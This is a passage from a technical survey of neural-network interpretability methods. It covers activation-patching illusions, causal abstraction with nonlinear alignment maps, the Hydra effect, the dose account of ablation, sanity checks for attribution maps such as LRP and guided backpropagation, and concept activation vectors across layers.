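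- The source activation is $(1, 0)$ and the base activation is $(-1, 0)$. The output is 0 on both prompts.
- Take $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the two numbers equally.
- Patching along $v$ turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, so the output rises to 1.
- Patching the whole activation gives $(1, 0)$, and the output stays at 0.

The first number makes the patch differ between prompts, and the second gives it an effect. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. They expect such pairs to be common in MLPs because an MLP's hidden layer is usually wider than the residual stream it writes to, so many directions in the hidden layer have no effect on the output.

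They found a case in indirect object identification, a task that asks a model to complete a sentence like "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to". A learned direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the position of the names, although an earlier analysis had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. On their measure of how far a patch moved the answer, patching the direction scored 46.7% and patching the whole layer scored −8%. They do not reject subspace patching in general, because they also found a direction in the residual stream that held up in further experiments on how the model used it.

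Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Part of the dispute is about how to describe the same vectors. In the two-number example, one can use the directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead of the original axes. The components along both directions then differ between the prompts and affect the output, but their effects cancel. The algebra is consistent with both a dormant pathway and two active ones that cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the second description, but think it implausible that cancelling pairs would occur in nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange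 a feature.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain in general when patching part of a state has more effect than patching the whole state. They prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts separately add up to the effect of patching the whole, as long as the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. In the example, patching one diagonal direction changes the output by +1, patching the other changes it by −1, and patching both changes it by 0. A part therefore has more effect than the whole exactly when patching the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. This can happen whether or not the part represents the feature cleanly.

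Training tends to find parts of a state that have more effect when patched than the whole state does. Distributed alignment search, a standard method, adjusts a direction until patching it produces the desired answer, and its usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction learned this way in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the total effect, the learned directions had close to that effect across fourteen models. Inside the network, the usual objective also found directions with more effect than the whole state at most of the sites they tested.

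This supports Wu and colleagues' view that training causes much of the problem, but it also supports Makelov and colleagues' practical warning that a larger effect from a learned direction is not better evidence that the model uses that direction. Patching the whole state at the same place is a useful comparison, although two real pathways could still cancel and produce a whole-state effect of zero.

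### Matching any network to any algorithm

Patching can also test the more ambitious claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. Suppose the task is to compute $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$, which is true when the items match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, researchers locate the part of a hidden layer that supposedly holds the result for the left pair and replace its activations with those from another input. If this changes the result from "equal" to "unequal", the final answer should flip. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

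The part that holds the result need not be a set of neurons. Researchers can pass the activations through an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and convert them back with $\phi^{-1}$. Most work restricts $\phi$ to linear functions, such as rotations. The framework behind these tests, causal abstraction, doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on $\phi$, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task, under these assumptions:

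- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues' result on language models makes the second assumption plausible and shows why the theorem is possible. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activation and compute whatever the algorithm would have computed from that input. After the swap, the inverse map can produce an activation that makes the network give the required answer, so the map performs the computation credited to the network.

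Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. Using nonlinear maps, they reached over 80% interchange accuracy on the pairs task in a small network with random weights, and 100% on indirect object identification in Pythia models with random weights. On the latter task, a linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own over training. In the network trained on the pairs task, the intermediate results became hard to find with linear maps in the third layer, but nonlinear maps worked almost equally well in every layer.

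This leaves researchers with a dilemma. A linear map may miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly, while an unrestricted one can find an algorithm that isn't there. Several things can restore content to the claim:

- An independent reason to expect a particular encoding can justify limiting the map to that kind.
- Researchers can report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map matched almost perfectly throughout training, but one- and two-layer maps did so only later on.
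- The map should work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on names it had not met in training, its accuracy was low.

The first two tests resemble the controls that Hewitt and Liang and others proposed for probes, and have the same weakness: nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map may be. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself. The test on new names is more direct because it can expose a map that has memorised its training examples.

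### The Hydra effect

Even with a well-chosen replacement, an ablation changes the input to later components, which may then offset the damage. Wang and colleagues noticed this when studying indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Attention heads they called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads, called backup name movers, did more of the copying. They suspected that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts.

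McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the model's top token when all later layers stay fixed. Its total effect is the change in that score when researchers replace the layer's output with activations from other prompts and let the later layers recompute their outputs.

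For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising because an ablation can also disrupt later layers, which should make the total effect at least as large. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 caused the attention in layer 20 to contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads. They also found that late MLPs often lower the top token's score, but lower it less when an attention layer that supports that token is ablated.

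For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. They were also fairly regular, and at layer 23 the attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. The model was trained without dropout, so the compensation doesn't require it.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with toy formulas. Let $x$ be an early component's contribution, $u$ its normal value, and $y = x + f(x, u)$ the output.

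- In erasure, $f = -x$. The later component cancels the earlier one, and ablating the earlier one removes the cancellation too.
- In self-repair, $f = 0$ while $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise. The later component does nothing until the earlier one fails.

Erasure and self-repair both leave $y$ the same after $x$ changes. In erasure the later component was already active, while in self-repair it becomes active only after the ablation.

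### Normalisation and anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation also occurs for single attention heads on ordinary text. They used several families of models and up to a million tokens of the kind of text the models had trained on. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

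where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

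The first is the final normalisation. If an ablation changes the factor that divides the state from $S$ to $S'$, the score changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and the state gets shorter so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Normalisation has offset 38% of the loss, although no later component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because such fractions can be extreme, and they had to cap them at 0% and 100%.

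The second mechanism is a neuron-level version of erasure. If a head adds $x$ to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the net contribution is $0.3x$. Ablating the head removes both the addition and the subtraction, so the score falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. Rushing and Nanda call the loss of the subtraction anti-erasure. In the last MLP layer, a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in that layer, the most responsive neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the responsible neurons changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

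They also suggest why compensation might exist. If the current state is a draft prediction and each layer reduces its remaining error, a later head will do a job that an earlier head has left undone. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads began copying names when the researchers fed them the state that the name movers normally receive. However, some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, did not seem to have replacements, so this explanation can't describe the whole network.

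### Ablation as a dose

A single ablation compares only two conditions, so it can't show whether a component started working after the damage or was already responding in proportion to its input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing a signal gradually.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, the researchers identified one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for 53–57% of the model's total effect on the verdict. For a core neuron with activation $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, let

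$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x), \qquad a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

The dose $\lambda$ sets the strength and sign of the neuron's signal. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has its partner's value, and at 0 it is halfway between the two and carries no signal about truth.

The researchers then measured how later components contributed to the verdict at each dose:

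1. Set the core to dose $\lambda$ and record the verdict margin, the score for the correct verdict minus the score for the wrong one.
2. Keep the core at that dose, and replace the later component's activation with its value on the partner statement. To get this value, run the partner with its own core at dose $\lambda$ too.
3. Subtract the second margin from the first. The result, $E$, is positive if the component supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it.

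Between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$, a straight line described most of the results well:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the component responds to the core, and "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal. For one neuron in layer 31 of Mistral, own is about −0.39 and $\gamma$ is about −0.40.

| Dose of the core | The neuron's contribution |
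|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −0.79 |
| 0 (no signal) | −0.39 |
| −1 (partner's value) | +0.01 |

In the intact model, this neuron responds to the core's signal by pushing against the verdict. Removing the signal weakens that opposing effect, so the neuron's contribution rises by 0.40. A researcher might mistake this rise for the start of compensation.

Ahmad and colleagues had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 that came after the core, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 had negative slopes, and the researchers call them counterweights. The other 16, which they call relays, had positive slopes and reinforce the core. A negative slope means that a component contributes less when the core's signal is strong than when it is weak, not that it always opposes the correct answer.

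They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a component's range, and the lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. A component that switched on only after the signal fell below a threshold would have produced a bend. The straight lines are still approximations. On the held-out doses, a quadratic curve had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error relative to measurement noise, though adding the curvature hardly changed the estimated slopes.

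Two further results suggest that the coupling exists before any intervention. Later components tended to have steeper slopes when what they read more closely matched what the core writes, judging from the weights alone (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The match predicted the size of a component's normal contribution about equally well, so it isn't specific to the slope. The same responses also appeared in versions of the models without instruction training, so instruction training did not create them.

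### Where the dose account disagrees with earlier work

On this account, the usual ablations set a dose that the experimenter hasn't chosen. For the neuron with values of 5 and 3, $a(\lambda) = 4 + \lambda$ on a true statement. Replacing its value with the average gives a dose of 0, while using its value from another statement gives 1 if that statement is true and −1 if it is false. Zeroing the neuron gives −4, a signal four times as strong as a full swap and in the opposite direction from normal. In GPT-2 small, averaging put one name mover outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs, and another for only 8%.

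Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains much of the apparent noise in self-repair, since replacing activations with values from random text gives a different dose each time. They reject Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that self-repair probably lacks a single mechanism. However, they tested true-or-false verdicts and one task about names, while Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text, so it is unclear whether the explanation holds there. The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that subtracts $0.7x$ in response to $x$ is a counterweight.

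They disagree more sharply about backup heads, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as normally inactive until another head fails. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads the core could affect followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including five that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups. The head with by far the steepest slope, −0.89, was one that other researchers had already found to suppress whatever token the model is predicting. One of the three exceptions had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the suppressing head, which lies between it and the core.

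The estimates for normalisation also differ. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in a component's contribution in the three models and strongest examples they checked. Rushing and Nanda estimated that it offsets roughly 30% of a head's effect. These percentages are shares of different things and come from different interventions. Removing a head usually shortens the state, but swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation still matters for deletion.

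The linear law doesn't describe strong interventions, such as many zero ablations, because for most components the response levels off beyond $\lambda = -1$. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays reflects how the researchers chose the components and needn't hold for whole networks. They don't rule out components that have almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Their results show that much apparent self-repair can come from opposition already present, but not that all of it does.

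### When an ablation changes almost nothing

Under the dose law, a component can look irrelevant because its own contribution and its slope nearly cancel. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has an own contribution of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so in the intact model it contributes only +0.002, and replacing its activation would barely change the verdict. If the core loses its signal, the same neuron contributes +0.095.

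*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how much this compensation can affect a search for important components. It ranks the attention heads of GPT-2 small, excluding three main name movers, by their effect on indirect object identification, and tests how well the ranking separates eight known backup heads from the rest. Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model gave an AUROC of 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew once the main name movers were removed raised this to 0.94.

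A small effect means that the output hardly depends on the component's normal activation for the replacement value and prompts tested, when the rest of the network is free to respond. To explain the original computation, a researcher also needs to know why the effect was small.

| Possible reason | A follow-up that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The component behaves the same on both prompts | Take the replacement from a prompt that differs in another way |
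| Another component is enough by itself | Remove both, or repair one in a corrupted run |
| Later components offset the loss | Compare the direct effect with the total effect |
| The component's contribution cancels in the intact model | Measure it while varying the signal it responds to |
| The network doesn't use the component for this task | The effect stays small in all of these tests |

The last explanation becomes more likely as the others fail, but there are too many possible combinations of backups to test them all. Single ablations are still a reasonable place to start. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones tend to stand out even after partial compensation. The risk of missing a component is greater when it is near the threshold for inclusion in a circuit, and on narrow tasks for which compensation may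 be complete. McGrath and colleagues add that more important components may be more robust to ablation. If so, ranking layers by the damage their removal causes would underrate some of those that contribute most in the intact network.

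## Explanations of inputs and concepts that depend on the layers

Many widely used explanations of neural networks, including attribution maps and concept vectors, involve no ablation or patching. An attribution map scores how much each part of an input, such as a pixel, contributes to one prediction. A concept vector represents an idea such as "striped" as a direction in one layer's activations. Hidden layers can make both misleading. Some attribution methods pass a score back through every layer, yet their maps hardly depend on what the later layers learned. An explanation based on concept vectors can change when the researcher picks another layer.

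### How relevance propagation works

The simplest attribution map is the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a quantity to share out, which its developers call relevance. Each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, until all of it reaches the input. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, it contributes $a_iw_{ij}$. A common version, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions:

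$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{[a_iw_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k [a_kw_{kj}]^+}\,R_j,$$

where $[u]^+$ is $u$ if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a wider family, the $\alpha\beta$ rules, which multiply the positive shares by $\alpha$ and subtract the negative shares multiplied by $\beta$. Setting $\alpha - \beta = 1$ keeps the total constant. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 6 receives contributions of +2, +1 and −1.

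| Rule | Relevance passed to +2 | To +1 | To −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: divide by the sum of all contributions | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| $z^+$ | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| $\alpha\beta$ with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 8 | 4 | −6 |

Each row adds up to 6, but the rules assign very different relevance to the input with the negative contribution. In transformers, several versions of LRP hold the attention pattern fixed and pass relevance only through the values that attention copies, so their maps don't explain why the model attended where it did.

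### The randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map meant to explain a trained network should change when someone destroys what the network learned. Like the resetting experiments described earlier, their test replaces learned weights with random ones, but it measures the change in the explanation instead of the accuracy:

1. Compute the map for an image using the trained network.
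2. Give the last layer random weights and compute the map again.
3. Continue down the network, one layer or block at a time, until all the weights are random.
4. Compare each map with the original, both by eye and with similarity scores.

| Method | How it scores the input | Result as layers become random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a small change in each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
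| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Map hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Map looks similar, but its signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient between a baseline image and the input, multiplied by the difference between them | Map looks similar, but its signs change |

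Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the test. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which can trace the outline of the object in a picture without using a network. Such a map looks plausible to a person, even if it contains no information about how the network classified the object.

A second test compared a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. In the second network, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape had no relation to its label.

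Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) later confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the guided backpropagation code had kept the maps identical even after the early layers were randomized. But with corrected code, the maps still didn't change when only the last layer was randomized. That layer turns features into class scores, so a method whose maps don't depend on it cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

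### Why the later layers have so little effect

Sixt and colleagues found that most other methods with modified backward rules fail too, including the $z^+$ rule and the usual $\alpha\beta$ rules. For the $z^+$ rule, they also proved why. Passing relevance back through one layer means multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries, so passing it through many layers means multiplying by a product of such matrices. Take two neurons per layer and the same matrix each time:

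$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each column gives the relevance that the two inputs receive from one output. (The $z^+$ rule would divide every entry by 3 so that each column adds up to 1, which leaves the directions unchanged.)

| Layers | Product | Cosine between columns | First input's share, explaining output 1 / output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$ | 0.80 | 67% / 33% |
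| 2 | $\begin{bmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{bmatrix}$ | 0.976 | 56% / 44% |
| 3 | $\begin{bmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{bmatrix}$ | 0.997 | 52% / 48% |

After one layer, the maps for the two outputs differ clearly, but after three they are nearly the same. This is because every column of $A^2$ is a positive mixture of the columns of $A$, so its direction lies between theirs. Each further multiplication narrows the range of possible directions. In the limit, all columns point the same way, and the product has the form $c\gamma^\top$. Multiplying this by any vector $v$ gives a multiple of $c$, so the vector passed back from the later layers can change only the map's overall scale or sign. Researchers normalise maps before displaying them, which also removes the scale.

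The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. In convolutional layers, the convergence can be slower or happen separately at each location in the image.

Negative entries can prevent this collapse. For example, the columns of $\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$ are at right angles, and so are the columns of each of its powers. But negative entries don't always prevent it, and in Sixt and colleagues' experiments the $\alpha\beta$ rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ still converged.

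To measure convergence in real networks, researchers replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors and passed both back. Under most modified rules, the cosine similarity of the results rose to at least 0.99. The two exceptions were the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient × input in ordinary ReLU networks, and DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance mix on the way back. When the researchers prevented this mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, because it applies a ReLU to the signal it sends back and tends to reconstruct the input.

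The collapse was also visible in the explanations. For one photograph, the $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Some practitioners use the basic rule for the final dense layers and an $\alpha\beta$ rule for the convolutional ones. With this combination, the later layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network without residual connections, could change the brightness of whole regions of the map but not the fine detail within them.

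### Signs, noise and surviving signals

The results for integrated gradients depend on how one compares the maps. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that trained and random networks gave similar explanations. In a 2018 note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly traced its finding for integrated gradients on handwritten digits to two choices in the analysis.

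One choice was to include the background. Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline, and nearly 80% of a typical digit image matches a black baseline. Two maps that share so many zeros have a high rank correlation whatever the network does. Leaving out those pixels reduced the correlation from nearly 1 to about 0.4. The other choice was to take absolute values. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so even random gradients produce maps with a correlation of about 0.42 when the signs are removed. The correlation fell to 0 when the signs were kept. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the fuller study, reports both versions.

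Keeping the sign matters because a pixel that counts for a class and one that counts against it look the same in an absolute-value map. But even signed attributions can resemble the originals after the layers are randomized. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that in a small network trained on wine-quality data, attributions from integrated gradients and gradient × input still had a correlation of about 0.5 with the originals after every layer was randomized. Methods that hide parts of the input and record the change in output passed this randomization test reliably.

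Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that changing a network's weights should change its explanations. They object to ranking methods by how much their maps change, because noise alone can produce a good score. The usual similarity measure for images includes the covariance between two maps, which is near zero if the maps are unrelated noise. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are very noisy, so they score well partly because of that noise, which has nothing to do with explaining the model.

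A good map may also have to stay partly the same. The early layers keep their learned weights until the end of the test, and if they don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can make the output depend on that patch. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues' theorem covers a randomly weighted neuron fed by two equally large groups of neurons, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Skip connections preserve even more. Randomising one late convolutional layer in ResNet-34, a residual network, left its class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have changed little.

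Binder and colleagues also compared the maps by covering the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred patches and recording how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants found regions with more influence on the score than the gradient methods did, which reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but not which of two passing methods is better.

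These objections explain why a map might survive randomisation, but not why a method would give the same map for a cat and a spaniel, since the network isn't randomised in that comparison. The blurring test may not detect this fault either. Sixt and colleagues point out that standard image collections mostly show one kind of object per picture, so a method can do well by marking the object whichever class it is supposed to explain.

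*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) addresses this with images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. With these images, guided backpropagation passed the sanity check, highlighting the shape in a network trained to name shapes and the digit in one trained to name digits. But networks trained for different tasks can also differ in their early layers, so the maps could differ in this way even if they hardly depend on the last layers.

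### Should networks with equal outputs get equal attributions?

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used axioms, or properties that any attribution should have, to choose a method. One is implementation invariance, which means that if two networks give the same output for every input, their attributions must be identical. As shown earlier, such networks can have very different hidden layers.

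Gradients satisfy this because they depend only on the function from input to output. A program can use the chain rule to calculate them layer by layer, but the result is the same for any layers that compute the function. LRP's rules change the calculation at each layer, so the chain rule no longer holds in general.

Consider two networks whose inputs, like pixel brightness, are never negative. Network D computes $y = x_1$ directly. Network E computes

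$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),$$

which also equals $x_1$. At the input $(1, 1)$, E's hidden neurons have the values 2 and 1, and both networks output 1.

| Method | Network D | Network E |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Basic LRP | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| LRP with the $z^+$ rule | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Under the $z^+$ rule, E's second hidden neuron gets no relevance because it contributes negatively. All the relevance goes to the first, which splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The basic rule gives the second neuron a relevance of −1, which cancels the relevance $x_2$ receives through the first. So whether LRP violates implementation invariance depends on the rule.

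Plain gradients have another weakness. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only possible cause of the rise. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to correct this while keeping implementation invariance. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of input $i$ is

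$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which here gives $x$ a score of 1.

The case for implementation invariance is that attribution divides credit for an output among the inputs, and this definition doesn't involve hidden layers. Training could have produced D or E, depending on the starting weights. A loan applicant whose score never depends on $x_2$ has no reason to care which one the bank uses, and a map that gave $x_2$ half the credit would mislead them.

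Someone who wants to know how the network works has good reason to reject the axiom. E adds $x_2$ and then subtracts it, while D never uses it, so a small error in E's weights can make its output depend on $x_2$. The difference is even greater between Sun and Toneva's networks, which check a list by sorting or by counting. If an explanation had to be identical for any two networks with equal outputs, it could not distinguish these algorithms.

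Both arguments are sound, because they concern different claims. Violating the axiom does not show that a method describes the mechanism. For example, the $z^+$ map of E differs from that of D, but it wrongly suggests that $x_2$ raises the output. A map with one number per input cannot express "adds $x_2$, then subtracts it". An explanation of the mechanism has to refer to the hidden neurons, but it should stay the same under trivial changes such as reordering them.

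*Playing the Network Backward* gives evidence that input maps can fail to show changes inside the network. It represents relevance as a distribution over routes from the output back to the input, and the map shows only where the routes end. When the researchers randomised an image transformer from the top down, the distribution moved about as far from the original as they would expect for unrelated random networks. But even after every layer was random, the sizes of the values in the $\alpha\beta$ map had a rank correlation of 0.45 with those in the original map.

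Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method can satisfy every reasonable axiom, so choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) in 2018 to describe what a network responds to in terms of concepts instead of pixels. To build a CAV for "striped", a researcher collects images with stripes and a set of random images, then trains a linear probe to separate the two groups by their activations at one layer. The CAV, $v$, is the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the striped images. A CAV alone shows only that the concept can be decoded from that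 layer.

Testing with CAVs (TCAV) adds a measure of the network's sensitivity to that direction. Let $h_k(a)$ be the score for class $k$ as a function of the layer's activation $a$. For each image in the class, the researcher computes

$$S = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v,$$

which is positive if a small step along $v$ would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive $S$. For example, if $S$ is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra pictures, "striped" has a score of 0.8 for "zebra" at that layer. Researchers compare this with the scores of vectors trained on random images to see whether it is higher or lower than chance would produce.

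### When a concept vector means the same at two layers

A person who asks whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras usually wants an answer about the network, but TCAV gives one for each layer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, worked out when the answers would have to agree. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations of an earlier layer into those of a later one. Concept vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ at these layers are consistent if, for every input,

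$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2.$$

Adding $v_1$ at the earlier layer then has exactly the same effect on everything afterwards as adding $v_2$ at the later one.

If $f$ is linear, with $f(a) = Ma + b$, then $v_2 = Mv_1$ works for every $a$. With a ReLU, there is generally no single $v_2$ that works for every $a$. For example, let $v_1 = 1$ in a layer with one neuron. If $a = 1$, adding $v_1$ raises the ReLU's output from 1 to 2, so $v_2$ would have to be 1. If $a = -1$, the output stays at 0, so $v_2$ would have to be 0.

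Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a smooth $f$, consistent vectors exist only if

$$f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b,$$

where $g$ is periodic and repeats exactly whenever $a$ moves by $v_1$. They consider it unlikely that a network would have a period that matches a concept vector. The condition is slightly less strict than it sounds, because $g$ may also be a function that doesn't vary along $v_1$ at all. In a residual network, for instance, a direction that the intervening layers neither read nor affect passes through unchanged. But a concept that those layers use in a nonlinear way will break the condition.

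In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, the ordinary vectors for "striped" at two layers were not consistent, though they were closer to consistent than random directions were. Adjusting the later vector to match the earlier one as well as possible still left an error.

TCAV counts only the sign of $S$, so inconsistent vectors can still give similar scores. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers on a scale from 0, where half of the layers put a concept above the random baseline, to 1, where all layers fall on the same side of it. Average agreement was 0.84 for networks trained on Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, and 0.87 for ResNet-50 with a selection of classes and concepts. But agreement was 0.5 or lower in 23% of the Elements cases and 14% of the ResNet-50 cases, so in those cases at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the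 rest.

Some disagreements between layers would change a researcher's conclusion. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although classifiers could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to raise the scores for tigers and leopards at a late layer but to have no effect at earlier ones. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the vectors at different layers represent different parts of the same concept. If so, each layer's result is correct but doesn't describe the whole network. They recommend computing CAVs at several layers.

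Agreement across layers wouldn't guarantee a correct answer either. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The concept "red" received high scores for the class "striped triangles" because its vector had become partly a vector for "triangle", although colour wasn't part of the class's definition. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on colour.

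### Building one concept vector across layers

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, tried to remove the choice of layer by combining the vectors from all of them:

1. For each layer, train an autoencoder that compresses its concept vectors to a common length and can expand them again.
2. Train another network to bring together the compressed vectors for the same concept from different layers, and to keep them apart from vectors trained on random images.
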